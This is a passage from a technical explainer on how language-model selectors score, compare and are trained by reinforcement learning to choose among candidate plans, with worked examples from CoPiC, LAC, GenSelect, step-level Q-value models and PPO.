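| C | −16 | 8 | under 0.1% | −2.0 | 20.5% | 14.1% |

The division makes each plan's share proportional to the geometric mean probability of its words, which is 22% for A, 30% for B and 14% for C. Without it, the selector would almost always choose A, largely because A is short.

The last column shows that duplicates act like votes. If a fourth generator also proposes B, the two copies together get 63% of the probability. A designer who doesn't want agreement to count can merge identical plans before the softmax, but two differently worded versions of B would still count twice.

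Before training, this score measures how plausible the plan's text is, not how much reward the plan will bring. For the task "put some vase in safe", the plan to put vase 1 in safe 1 is a very plausible continuation, even if the agent is holding nothing. Tan and colleagues note that language models give higher probability to words that already appear in the prompt, so they name useful objects in the scene description. Small changes in wording also affect the score, and leaving "the" out of "pick up the tomato" makes "tomato" extremely improbable.

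Reinforcement learning then raises the scores of plans that earn reward. Tian and colleagues found that their trained selector had success rates 20% to 60% higher than random choice on two types of household task. They did not compare it with the same model before training, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from plausibility alone.

#### Words or tokens

Dividing by the number of tokens, rather than the number of words, favours words that the model splits into pieces. In TWOSOME's kitchen, "chop" consists of the tokens "ch" and "op". The model gives "ch" a probability of up to 20%, but after "ch" it gives "op" a probability of 90% to 99%. If the first token has a probability of 10% and the second 95%, the whole word has a probability of 9.5%. The geometric mean over the two tokens is 31%, so "chop" would score higher than a one-token word with a probability of 20%. Dividing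 by the number of words compares 9.5% with 20% and ranks the two words correctly.

Tan and colleagues trained all three versions on four tasks. The version that divides by the number of words learned the best policy on all four. The version without division learned quickly at first on three of the tasks, then suddenly got much worse. Dividing by the number of tokens slowed learning on the two kitchen tasks. The results are averages over only three training runs, but they fit the explanation.

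Dividing a plan's total log-probability by its word count may overcorrect for length in CoPiC, because the prompt already contains the candidate plans. Once the model has read the first few words of a plan, it can predict the rest by copying from the prompt, so the remaining words add almost nothing to the total. Suppose the first word of each plan has a log-probability of −2 and every later word −0.02. A four-word plan then averages −0.52 and a ten-word plan −0.22, so the longer plan scores higher only because of its length. Tian and colleagues do not report whether this happens. Training could correct it if longer plans do not receive higher rewards.

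The division also limits how confident the selector can become. If the model predicted every word of B with certainty and A and C stayed the same, B's share would be 1 / (1 + 0.22 + 0.14), or about 74%. Training can raise it further only by making the text of the other plans less likely. For B to reach 95%, the typical word probabilities of A and C must add up to no more than about 5%.

### A value from two words

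The probability of the words GOOD and BAD can also serve as a score. Dong, Duan and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Decision-Making of Large Language Models via Actor-Critic*, use this in LAC, a system that chooses among single actions. For each candidate action, a language model first predicts what will happen over the next few steps. The prompt then includes this prediction, and LAC compares the probabilities of the two words:

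$$Q_{\text{LAC}} = \log \frac{P(\text{GOOD})}{P(\text{BAD})}$$

This is the logarithm of the odds of success, so it can be negative, and 0 means an even chance. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no discount, it ranks actions in the same order as the ordinary Q, provided that the model's probabilities are right. The score depends only on the ratio of the two words' probabilities, so 3% and 1% give the same score as 75% and 25%, even though in the first case the model would usually have written some other word.

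LAC combines this score with the probability π(a) that the model, acting as the actor, gives to action a:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a) \propto \pi(a)\, e^{\alpha Q_{\text{LAC}}(a)}$$

The constant α sets how far the score moves the choice away from the actor's probabilities. At α = 0 the choice depends only on the actor, and as α grows without limit, it depends only on the score. Dong and colleagues derive the formula by finding the policy that maximizes the average score minus a penalty for differing from the actor. The penalty is 1/α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

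For example, suppose the actor gives the safe plan a probability of 0.6 and the drawer plan 0.4, and the chances of success read from the model are 0.3 and 0.6, or odds of 0.43 and 1.5. With α = 1, the products are 0.26 and 0.60, so the selector chooses the drawer plan. With α = 0.2, they are 0.51 and 0.43, so it chooses the safe plan. The choice switches at α ≈ 0.32.

SayCan multiplies by the probability of success, whereas LAC with α = 1 multiplies by the odds. The difference is large when success looks nearly certain. Raising the probability from 0.90 to 0.99 increases SayCan's factor by 10% but multiplies LAC's by 11. An overconfident estimate therefore distorts LAC's scores more than SayCan's, unless α is small.

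The evidence that this score tracks success is encouraging but indirect. On 134 ALFWorld tasks, Dong and colleagues found that the score of the chosen action tended to rise during successful episodes and fall during failed ones. Its correlation with the number of steps taken so far was 0.34 in successful episodes and −0.41 in failed ones. This doesn't show that the score can rank the alternatives available at one moment, as a selector must, because a score that rose equally for every candidate would show the same correlation.

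The final choice was ranked first by both parts of the formula, the actor and the score, in 50% of cases, by the actor alone in 29%, by the score alone in 19%, and by neither in 2%. Adding the score therefore changed the actor's first choice about a fifth of the time. Combining the two parts gave better results than using either alone.

Predicting the future for each candidate plan adds computation to every step. LAC still used less computation in total than most of the methods it was compared with, because it completed more tasks before reaching the step limit. The scoring formula doesn't use the environment's reward, so if the model keeps predicting that a vase is on shelf 1, the plan to look there keeps getting a high score, no matter how often it fails.

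### Written verdicts

A language model can also write an assessment of each plan and end with a verdict. The DEI committee for software patches works this way, with grades from 1 to 10 that it averages over repeated runs. Toshniwal, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *GenSelect*, tested a version for mathematics in which the model checks one solution at a time and finishes with yes or no. If v is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the average over m verdicts on plan i is

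$$\bar v_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_{ij}$$

This average is noisy unless m is large. Suppose one plan would get a yes 70% of the time and another 60%. With eight verdicts each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.24, more than twice the true difference of 0.10. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 180 verdicts per plan. Grades can separate plans with fewer samples if the judge uses the scale consistently. As with repeated samples from a generator, averaging does not remove a mistake that the judge makes every time.

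A verdict can be text with no number. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) trains a critic to write critiques of actions and uses these critiques to improve the policy. To rank plans from such critiques, a selector would need a further step that turns the text into a grade or a comparison.

### Scoring plans separately or together

The yes-or-no judge evaluates one plan at a time. GenSelect instead puts all the candidates in one prompt, and the model outputs the index of its choice. This joint scoring can produce a choice without giving any plan a numerical score. Repeating the selection and counting how often each index comes up would give each plan a score.

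Toshniwal and colleagues compared the two methods using the same model, QwQ-32B, on 256 contest problems with 64 solutions each. Joint scoring reached 72.1% accuracy and the yes-or-no judge 69.1%, a difference of about eight problems. Taking the most common answer gave 68.4%, and a perfect selector would have reached 85.2%.

Accuracy stayed between 72.1% and 72.6% whether the model compared solutions in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, so the benefit seems to come from making comparisons at all, not from seeing many candidates at once. The model is prompted to look for contradictions, such as two mathematical solutions with different final answers, which can't both be right. The benefit may be smaller for plans, because two different plans may both work.

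#### Cost and context length

The number of comparisons depends heavily on how many candidates are compared at once. Comparing every pair among 64 candidates takes 2,016 comparisons. A knockout tournament between pairs takes 63 comparisons in six rounds, while one with groups of up to 16 takes five comparisons in two rounds. Judging each candidate separately takes 64 calls, or 512 with eight verdicts per candidate, but these can all run at the same time.

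Larger groups of candidates need longer prompts. QwQ-32B can handle 40,960 tokens, including its own reasoning, and Toshniwal and colleagues used summaries of the solutions to save space. They later trained a small selector of this kind with 2 to 16 candidates per prompt and discarded prompts longer than 16,000 tokens. With 16 candidates, that leaves about 1,000 tokens for each.

Household plans are much shorter, so context length is hardly a problem for CoPiC. Scoring by likelihood also takes little compute because the model only reads the plans, whereas writing a verdict can take thousands of tokens. The compute still grows with the number of options. Tan and colleagues describe this as a major limitation of TWOSOME, which must score every valid action at every step. CoPiC scores only the three plans its programs propose.

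#### Order effects

A joint prompt has to list the candidates in some order, and the order can affect the choice. In its final tests, GenSelect repeated the selection 32 times with the candidates shuffled and took a majority vote. Shuffling keeps one plan from always benefiting from its position. In an earlier comparison, repeating the selection eight times and voting raised accuracy from 72.1% to 73.4%. Voting also reduces random variation, so this gain doesn't measure the effect of order.

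The order of the candidates could cause a different problem in training. If generator 2 always appears second and usually proposes the best plan, a selector can earn high reward by choosing the second plan without using its content. It would then act like a router and fail when the order changed or generator 2 got worse. Shuffling the candidates during training removes this shortcut.

Scoring each plan in its own prompt avoids order effects and lets the system keep old scores when a new candidate arrives. With a softmax over these separate scores, a new plan lowers the probabilities of existing plans A and B but leaves their ratio unchanged. In joint scoring, a new plan can reverse the ranking of A and B.

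CoPiC combines the two methods. It computes a separate likelihood for each plan, but its prompt contains all the candidates, so each plan's score can depend on the others and on their order. Adding a second copy of B would therefore change the softmax and also repeat B's words in the prompt. The repetition could make those words even more likely, and B's joint share could rise above the 63% in the table.

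#### Comparing plans from different generators

Scores from different generators are not directly comparable. One language model may give its plan a probability of 0.6, while another gives an equally good plan 0.2 because it spreads its probability over several wordings of the same plan. A formula like LAC's would then wrongly favour the first plan. Having one model score all the plans is safer, but its scores may still be biased towards a familiar style. A likelihood score could favour plans from a generator with similar training, and a judge could give higher grades to longer explanations.

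Putting all the plans in the same format, such as a plain list of commands, removes some of these differences. Checking the scores for each generator separately also helps. If plans with a score of 0.8 succeed 80% of the time for one generator and 50% for another, the score is not calibrated across generators. A selector that compares these scores directly will choose the second generator's plans too often.

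Joint comparison avoids some of this because it doesn't need a common numerical scale, but a plan's style can still influence the choice. A joint selector needs the "none of these" option to reject every plan, whereas a selector with calibrated separate scores can compare each score with a threshold.

### Sampling in training, the top score in use

After scoring the plans, a selector can take the highest-scoring plan or draw one at random, with probability proportional to its score. SayCan and LAC take the top score. CoPiC draws at random, so with the shares in the table it would pick plan B 46% of the time.

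Random choice is useful in training because the selector learns a plan's reward only when the agent carries the plan out. If it always chose B, it might never discover that A gets a higher reward. A designer can control the randomness by dividing the averages z by a temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.25, B's share rises from 46% to 75%, while a temperature above 1 makes the shares more equal. Toshniwal and colleagues trained their small selector at a temperature of 1.5, but in their case the randomness applies to each token of the written reasoning as well as to the final choice.

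After training, choosing the plan with the top score usually makes sense if the scores rank the plans well. Suppose plans A, B and C have true values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, and B has the top score. Drawing a plan at random using the shares in the table gives an average value of 0.50, while always choosing B gives 0.60. If the true values of B and C were swapped, B would be the worst plan, and always choosing it would give 0.30, compared with 0.43 for drawing by the same shares.

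Always taking the top score can also make the agent repeat a failed plan. Suppose the safe plan scores highest while the agent is holding nothing. The plan fails and the room looks the same, so the programs propose the same three plans and the selector picks the safe plan again. If the selector instead draws at random and the safe plan has a 46% chance each time, the chance of picking it five times in a row is about 2%. If the failed attempt were added to the prompt, the selector could also learn to lower that plan's score.

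## Long-term reward in the choice of a plan

The best plan in the long term is the one with the highest Q. For a plan of several commands, Q is the reward the agent collects while carrying out the plan, plus the discounted value of the situation the agent is in afterward. Tian and colleagues designed CoPiC's selector to pick plans for their long-term reward because short-term feedback leaves out the value of that later situation.

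### Plans that last several steps

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, give a formula for the value of what they call an option. An option is a course of action with a rule for choosing actions, a rule for when to stop, and a set of states in which it can start. A list of commands is a simple option that stops when the list ends. If the agent starts option o in state s at time t and the option lasts k steps, its value is

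$$Q^{\mu}(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{k} V^{\mu}(s_{t+k})\right]$$

The formula takes an average because the rewards, the final state and k may be uncertain. Here μ is the policy that chooses the options. In a system like CoPiC, this policy consists of the selector and the generators that supply its candidates.

The value of a plan therefore depends on how the agent will choose later plans. Carrying the vase to a closed safe is valuable if a generator will then propose opening the safe and the selector will pick that proposal. Otherwise, the trip is worth nothing. Training the selector can change which plan is best now, even if the room and the candidates stay the same.

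Suppose plan A gives a reward of 1 now, plan B gives a reward of 3 two steps later, and neither leads to any further reward. Plan A is worth 1 at any discount factor. Plan B is worth 0.9² × 3 = 2.43 at a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.75 at 0.5, and it is the better choice above about 0.58. Rewards after the first plan can change which choice is better. If A takes one step and can be repeated, the agent can complete it three times in the time B takes. At a discount factor of 0.9, those three rounds are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, which is more than B's 2.43.

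The factor γᵏ also makes long plans less attractive. With a discount of 0.9, a final state worth 0.9 adds 0.81 to the value of a one-command plan but only 0.31 to that of a ten-command plan. Discounting once per plan instead of once per command would add 0.81 to both, so the discount would no longer favor the shorter plan.

The agent doesn't have to finish a plan it has started. Sutton and colleagues prove that if continuing the current option is worth less than choosing again, switching never lowers the agent's value. In their navigation example, an agent that completed every leg between landmarks took 600 steps to reach its goal. Switching early cut this to 474, and the shortest possible route took 425. The proof assumes that the agent knows the values exactly. A real selector has wrong scores for some plans and sometimes draws a poor plan at random, so CoPiC's programs can undo each other's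 work.

### Generalised policy improvement

Suppose a designer has several policies and can estimate how well each would do if it continued alone after any given action. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent can combine such policies without doing much worse than the best of them. At each step, it takes the action with the highest estimated value under any of the policies:

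$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

If every estimate is within ε of the true value, then for every state and action

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With exact estimates, the combined policy is at least as good as every policy in the set. It can be strictly better when different policies are best in different states.

The proof is easiest to follow with exact estimates. Let Q_max(s, a) be the highest value of action a in state s under any of the old policies. Suppose the agent takes action a, uses the new rule for one step, and then follows whichever old policy is best from there. The new rule picks the action with the highest Q_max, which is at least as good as any old policy's choice, so the agent gets at least Q_max(s, a). By the same argument, using the rule for a second step cannot lower the value. Repeating the argument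 indefinitely shows that always using the rule also gives at least Q_max(s, a).

When the estimates are off by up to ε, each repetition can lose up to (1 + γ)ε. With discounting, these losses total at most (1 + γ)ε/(1 − γ). Converting estimated values back into true ones adds up to another ε, for a total of at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

The loss can be large even when the estimates are good. For ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.95, it can reach 0.04/0.05 = 0.8. If the agent earns 1 for success and the best generator alone has a value of 0.9, the theorem guarantees only 0.1. Lowering the possible loss to 0.05 would require estimates within 0.00125. This is a worst case, in which the errors repeatedly lead the agent to choose bad actions, and typical losses may be much smaller. But errors do bias the choice towards actions whose values are overestimated. Barreto and colleagues reduce this problem in their algorithm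 by continuing to update whichever estimate determined the choice.

Several of the theorem's assumptions fail for plans from language models. The error bound covers every state and action, and a language model can write an unlimited number of plans, but the proof works as long as the agent compares each generator's own proposal. The estimates must still be accurate for all the proposals in every state the agent can reach, which nobody can check. The policies must also stay fixed, whereas a generator's policy changes whenever someone edits its prompt or updates its model. The state must include everything relevant to the future, but CoPiC's selector doesn't see the agent's earlier observations. CoPiC also has no separate value estimate for each generator, so it doesn't apply the rule.

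The guarantee can be useless even when all the assumptions hold. In the vase example, each of the three specialists can do only one part of the task, so at the start no single action followed by one specialist working alone will get the vase into the safe. Every value in the formula is then zero, and the theorem guarantees only a return of at least zero. The options formula can give the right plan a positive value because V^μ accounts for the selector's later choices.

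In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prove a result with a weaker condition for a selector that chooses among several actions sampled from one generator. The selector improves on the generator if its choices have a positive advantage on average over the states that the combined agent visits, even if it chooses badly in some of them. The return improves by the average advantage divided by 1 − γ, so with a discount factor γ of 0.95, an average advantage of 0.01 per choice adds 0.2.

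This approach was tested with untrained selectors on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. One generator, Qwen3.6-35B, solved 47.5% of tasks alone, 52.8% when a selector chose among four candidate actions at each turn, and 55.2% with eight candidates. The larger K2-Horizon-375B solved 73.3% alone, 77.9% with four candidates, and 76.7% with eight. The agents also needed 40% to 50% fewer turns, although writing and comparing the candidates took 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens in total. The selectors, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each solve more than 80% of these tasks when they act as the agent, so anyone with access to them would probably do better to have them carry out the tasks.

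### Where the values come from

The simplest way to estimate a plan's value is to wait until the task ends and use the final return. This requires no value estimator, and the average is accurate with enough episodes. But a single outcome doesn't show which plan caused it. Suppose the agent wastes a round on shelf 1, then finds the vase in drawer 1 and puts it in the safe. The shelf plan gets almost the same credit as the drawer plan. If one plan leads to success 60% of the time and another 50%, measuring the difference with a standard error of 5 points takes about 200 episodes per plan.

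Credit assignment means working out which decisions deserve credit for a result. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) criticizes current agent training methods for relying on a single final reward. Comparing individual steps gives more specific credit, but the estimates are noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes step-level credit with credit from the final reward, in proportions that depend on how improbable the agent's response is at each step.

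Bootstrapping avoids the wait by using a value estimator. After an option has run for k steps and ended in state s′, the method described by Sutton and colleagues updates its estimate by

$$Q(s,o) \leftarrow Q(s,o) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma^k \max_{o'} Q(s',o') - Q(s,o)\right]$$

Here r is the discounted reward collected along the way and α sets the size of the update. These updates spread information about a reward at the end of the task backwards, and longer plans carry it further each time. In a grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues computed values with a related method that uses a known model of the environment. Accurate values spread by one cell per round of updates when the method used single moves, but covered the whole grid in two rounds when it used options that led from one doorway to the next.

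Bootstrapping passes errors from each estimate to the one before it. The maximum in the formula also biases the estimates upwards, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains. Suppose two plans are each worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low. The maximum will be 0.6 three times out of four, so it averages 0.55. With eight such plans, it averages almost 0.6. Sparse rewards make these problems worse, and *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) notes that estimators trained on them still have difficulty comparing actions reliably.

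Tree search tries several actions from the same state and follows each to see how it turns out. Because the state is the same, any consistent difference in the results must come from the actions. This takes many extra runs, and the environment has to return to an earlier state before each one, which Bhandari and colleagues point out is often impractical. A simulator can reset a room, but an agent working on someone's computer can't take back an email. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) has a language model simulate the results instead, so the values are only as good as the simulation. To save runs, *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a language model judge which part of an episode was decisive, then uses new runs to measure the advantage of only that part.

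### Step-level Q-values from tree search

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, used tree search only to produce training data. They then trained a small model to rank actions, so the agent would not need to search during use. They tested this on WebShop and HotPotQA. In WebShop, an agent shops on a simulated website and receives a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how well its purchase matches the request. In HotPotQA, it looks up answers in Wikipedia and receives a reward of 0 or 1.

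The agent that supplied the data ran on Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. For each training task, the search built a tree in which each branch was an action. It moved down the tree by repeatedly choosing the state with the highest value of

$$V(s) + \sqrt{\frac{\eta \ln N(\text{parent})}{N(s)}}$$

where V is the average result from that state so far, N counts visits, and η was set to 2. The square root is large for states that the search has rarely visited, so they also get a chance. At the end of the branch, the agent proposed five new actions and played on from them until the task ended or it ran out of steps. The search then used the result to update the averages along the path. It repeated this up to 30 times per task and stopped early if it found a perfect solution. The Q-value of an action was the average for the state it led to.

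Thirty rounds are too few for accurate values, but they can often show which of two actions is better. Zhai and colleagues therefore trained the small model on pairs. They took the most successful path in each tree and, at every step, paired its action with the alternative that had the lowest Q-value. The model was Phi-1.5, with 1.3 billion parameters. Its score for action a, given the task and the history h, is

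$$q(a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid h)}$$

An action's score, q, compares the probability of the action's text under the trained model with its probability under a reference copy from before this training. Training minimises −log σ(q(a_w) − q(a_l)), where a_w is the better action, a_l is the worse one and σ is the logistic function. This loss shrinks as the better action's score rises relative to the worse one's. The method is a step-by-step version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train language models on comparisons.

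Dividing by the reference probability removes much of the advantage that common words have in CoPiC's score. But like other models trained on comparisons, this one can't reliably reject all the candidates, and its scores can't be used as values for bootstrapping. *AgentPRM* (2025) instead trains a model to predict each action's Q-value by minimising the squared error, so the model's output is an estimate of the chance of success.

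During use, the agent proposed five actions at each step and carried out the one with the highest score. Zhai and colleagues also gave the same scoring model, trained only on Phi-3-mini's data, to three other agents. The table shows the average reward on 100 test tasks of each kind.

| Agent | WebShop, alone | WebShop, with scoring model | HotPotQA, alone | HotPotQA, with scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
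| Phi-3-mini | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.50 |

All the agents improved, and Phi-3-mini gained the most on both tasks. Llama's 4-point gain on HotPotQA could be chance, since there were only 100 test questions. The Q-values in the training data reflect how well Phi-3-mini does after each action. An action that only a stronger agent could follow up on may therefore get a low Q-value, which would steer GPT-4-turbo away from it. This effect did not cancel the benefit. Collecting the data with GPT-4o-mini itself raised that agent's HotPotQA score only from 0.44 to 0.46.

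Choosing at every step also beat an ideal choice among complete attempts. When Phi-3-mini made five full attempts at each WebShop task and the researchers kept the one with the highest true reward, the average reward was 0.50, the most any selector could get from those attempts. Step-by-step selection reached 0.61. A good early choice leads to situations that may not occur in any of the five attempts.

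The step-level scoring model's average on WebShop rose from 0.50 with three candidates per step to 0.61 with five, but only to 0.63 with seven. A version trained to compare complete attempts, without labels for individual steps, reached only 0.50 with five candidates, so the step labels from the search were important. The step-level model ranked 83% of held-out pairs correctly on WebShop but only 67% on HotPotQA. Zhai and colleagues attribute the lower figure partly to HotPotQA's all-or-nothing reward, which makes it harder to tell actions apart.

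### Predicted outcomes instead of one number

A single score doesn't show why a plan is bad. In *Planning without Search*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2025) train a goal-conditioned critic to evaluate proposed thoughts, which are short descriptions of what the agent intends to do, such as stressing a charity's achievements to a possible donor. The critic takes an outcome g as an extra input and estimates Q(s, thought, g), the likelihood that the thought will lead to g from state s.

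The method trains the critic by bootstrapping on recorded episodes, including unsuccessful ones. For each step, it treats a later situation from the same episode as the outcome and gives a reward of 1 for reaching it. A language model first summarises the situations and turns the summaries into vectors, so the critic can be a very small network.

During use, GPT-4 proposes a thought and generates two good and two bad possible outcomes. The critic estimates the likelihood of each, and GPT-4 can then revise the thought. In one dialogue with a sceptical donor, the agent planned to talk about the charity's achievements. The critic gave an 11% chance that the donor would become interested and a 58% chance that the donor would remain unconvinced, so the agent changed its plan to offering financial reports.

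Hong and colleagues tested the method on WebShop, on the hidden-role game Avalon, and on persuading simulated donors to contribute up to $2. They also tested versions that left out part of the method, with 100 test runs for each.

| Version | WebShop success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Critic gives only a chance of success | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
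| Agent picks from five thoughts, no revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
| Full method | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

On WebShop, the full method matched the success rate of the best tree-search system in the comparison and took 5 seconds per decision instead of 46.

The table doesn't test a trained selector, so it doesn't show that a single number is useless for choosing a plan. The agent that received a number had to use it to rewrite its thought, and a low number doesn't indicate what to change. In the version without revision, GPT-4 made the choice, rather than the critic automatically picking the thought with the highest value. Zhai and colleagues used a single score to choose among actions, and this doubled Phi-3-mini's reward on WebShop.

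A selector could also use the predicted outcomes directly, by weighting each outcome's likelihood by how good or bad the outcome is and adding up the results. Barreto and colleagues' successor features similarly predict how much of each relevant feature a policy will encounter, and a weighted sum of these predictions gives the policy's value. If the designer's priorities change, only the weights need to change. If a language model writes the outcomes, however, overlapping outcomes would count twice, and any outcome the model left out would not count.

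*Natural Language Actor-Critic* extends bootstrapping to text. Its critic learns to describe what will happen after an action, and the training target combines the actual next step with the critic's own description of what follows. To test the critiques in simulated customer service, Hong and colleagues had another language model convert them into probabilities of success. These probabilities explained 33% of the variation in returns on retail tasks, up from 18% before training. A critic trained on the same episodes to output a number explained 41%. But the text was more useful for improving the agent. A 7-billion-parameter agent solved 42% of the retail tasks when trained on actions revised in response to the critiques, and 29% when trained on the best of several sampled actions.

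## Training a selector by reinforcement learning in the environment

CoPiC's selector learns from the rewards the agent earns on practice tasks. The agent carries out one plan at a time and the selector trains on the outcome, so training needs no expert plans or tree search. A large language model rewrites the planning programs during the same practice, so the plans change while the selector is learning to choose among them.

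### The training loop

Tian and colleagues' procedure uses n = 3 programs. It updates the selector every K = 128 steps and rewrites the programs every N = 20 episodes, where an episode is one attempt at one task. A summary of M = 5 episodes guides each rewrite.

1. The language model writes three planning programs for a type of task, such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere. Its prompt contains the available commands, a description of the task and a worked example from a different type of task.
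2. Each program reads the instruction I and the current observation o and outputs a plan.
3. TinyLlama, the small language model that serves as the selector, scores the three plans by the likelihood of their text and draws one in proportion to the scores.
4. The agent carries out the chosen plan p. The system stores (I, o, p, r, o′), where r is the reward and o′ is the new observation, and the programs propose again.
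5. Every 128 steps, PPO updates the selector on the stored data, and the system then deletes the data.
6. After 20 episodes, training stops if the success rate has reached a threshold. Otherwise the language model reads the last five episodes, each marked as a success or a failure, and writes new programs.

After training, the agent uses the finished programs and selector on new tasks and no longer queries the large model. In the conference version, Tian and colleagues also stop the random draws after training, so the selector always takes the highest-scoring plan.

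The loop needs some early success. In NetHack the only reward is 1 for finishing a task, so if the first programs never finish one, every stored reward is 0 and the selector has nothing to learn from. Tian and colleagues list as a limitation that the language model must write code well enough for its first programs to gather useful experience.

### One update of the selector

PPO needs an advantage for each stored plan, meaning how much better the plan turned out than the value estimator predicted. In the vase example, with a discount of 0.9, the estimated value is 0.6 before the agent finds the vase and 0.9 once the vase is in view. If opening drawer 1 reveals the vase, the advantage of the drawer plan is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.6 = +0.21. If the agent had first wasted a turn at the safe, the plan for that turn would have an advantage of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.06. Both plans belong to the same successful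 episode and neither earns a reward, so the difference in their advantages comes from the value estimator. PPO usually combines these one-step advantages over several steps using generalized advantage estimation, which *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions in its account of PPO.

PPO then compares the selector's current probability for the plan with its probability when the agent chose it:

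$$\rho = \frac{C_\theta(p \mid o, I, \{p_1, \dots, p_n\})}{C_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(p \mid o, I, \{p_1, \dots, p_n\})}$$

Here θ stands for the selector's trainable weights. Training adjusts them to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\right)\right]$$

where A is the advantage and the clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

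Suppose the advantage is +2, ε is 0.2, and the plan's probability has risen from 0.40 to 0.56, a ratio of 1.4. The first term is 1.4 × 2 = 2.8 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the objective takes the smaller value, 2.4. It stays at 2.4 for any ratio above 1.2, so raising the plan's probability above 0.48 doesn't increase the objective for this sample. An advantage of 2 could occur in the StarCraft task, where one plan can produce several rewarded units, but not in NetHack with accurate value estimates, because the total return there is at most 1.

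The minimum matters when the advantage is negative. Suppose the plan's advantage is −2 but its probability has risen by the same ratio of 1.4, perhaps because of other samples. The two terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The objective takes −2.8, which still improves as the ratio falls, so training can undo a change in the wrong direction however large it is. If the ratio has already fallen to 0.7, the terms are −1.4 and −1.6, and the objective stays at −1.6 if the ratio falls further. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, describes the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective and states that, without a constraint, the policy would change far too much in one update.

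Clipping has no effect at the start of an update, when the old and new selectors are identical and every ratio is 1. It can take effect in later batches or on repeated passes over the same data. Tan and colleagues, whose TWOSOME system CoPiC's selector is modeled on, found that repeated passes made training unstable, so they use each sample only once.

#### What happens to the other plans

Raising one plan's probability lowers its rivals' total, because the probabilities sum to one. The gradient shows how the loss is shared. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual policy-gradient estimate as the average of ∇ log π(a | s) times the advantage. For a softmax over plan scores z, the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen plan i is

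$$\frac{\partial \log C(p_i)}{\partial z_j} = \begin{cases} 1 - C(p_i) & \text{if } j = i \\ -C(p_j) & \text{if } j \ne i \end{cases}$$

A positive advantage raises the chosen plan's score and lowers every other plan's score in proportion to its own probability. In the scoring table, the invented plans A, B and C have probabilities of 33.8%, 45.7% and 20.5%. If the agent carries out B and the advantage is +2, a step size of 0.1 raises B's score by 0.109 and lowers those of A and C by 0.068 and 0.041. The new probabilities are 30.9%, 49.8% and 19.3%.

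Plan A loses more than plan C only because it started with a higher probability. The agent didn't try A, which might have been better than B, and A can recover only if a later random draw selects it. In the real selector, the three scores share the same weights, so an update cannot change each score exactly as the formula specifies.

Duplicate plans weaken the training signal. If the program behind C had proposed B instead, the two copies of B would together have a probability of 73.0%, and the derivative for B's score would be 0.27 instead of 0.54. If all three programs propose the same plan, each entry has a probability of one third whatever the weights are, and the derivative is zero. The selector then learns nothing from that step about how to choose, even if the plan brings a large reward, so its training stops if the programs improve until they agree.

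### The two trained parts

TinyLlama's own weights stay frozen. Low-rank adaptation leaves a weight matrix W₀ in place and adds a product of two thin matrices to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If W₀ has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B and A together contain 32,768, less than 1% as many. In Tan and colleagues' design, the added product starts at zero, so the untrained selector behaves exactly like the language model it came from. At first it chooses plans by how plausible they are under that model, and its choices change only as it is trained on rewards.

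In TWOSOME, the value estimator is a multilayer perceptron, a small stack of ordinary network layers. It takes the language model's internal representation of the last token in the observation prompt and outputs one number. It starts from random weights, so Tan and colleagues give it a larger learning rate than the LoRA matrices. They also leave out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, because the random changes would disturb PPO's comparison of old and new probabilities.

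Because the prompt lists the candidate plans, CoPiC's value estimate can depend on them if the estimator reads the prompt in the same way. This would be useful because a room has a higher value when one of the three programs proposes a good plan than when all three propose putting an object in the safe while the agent is holding nothing.

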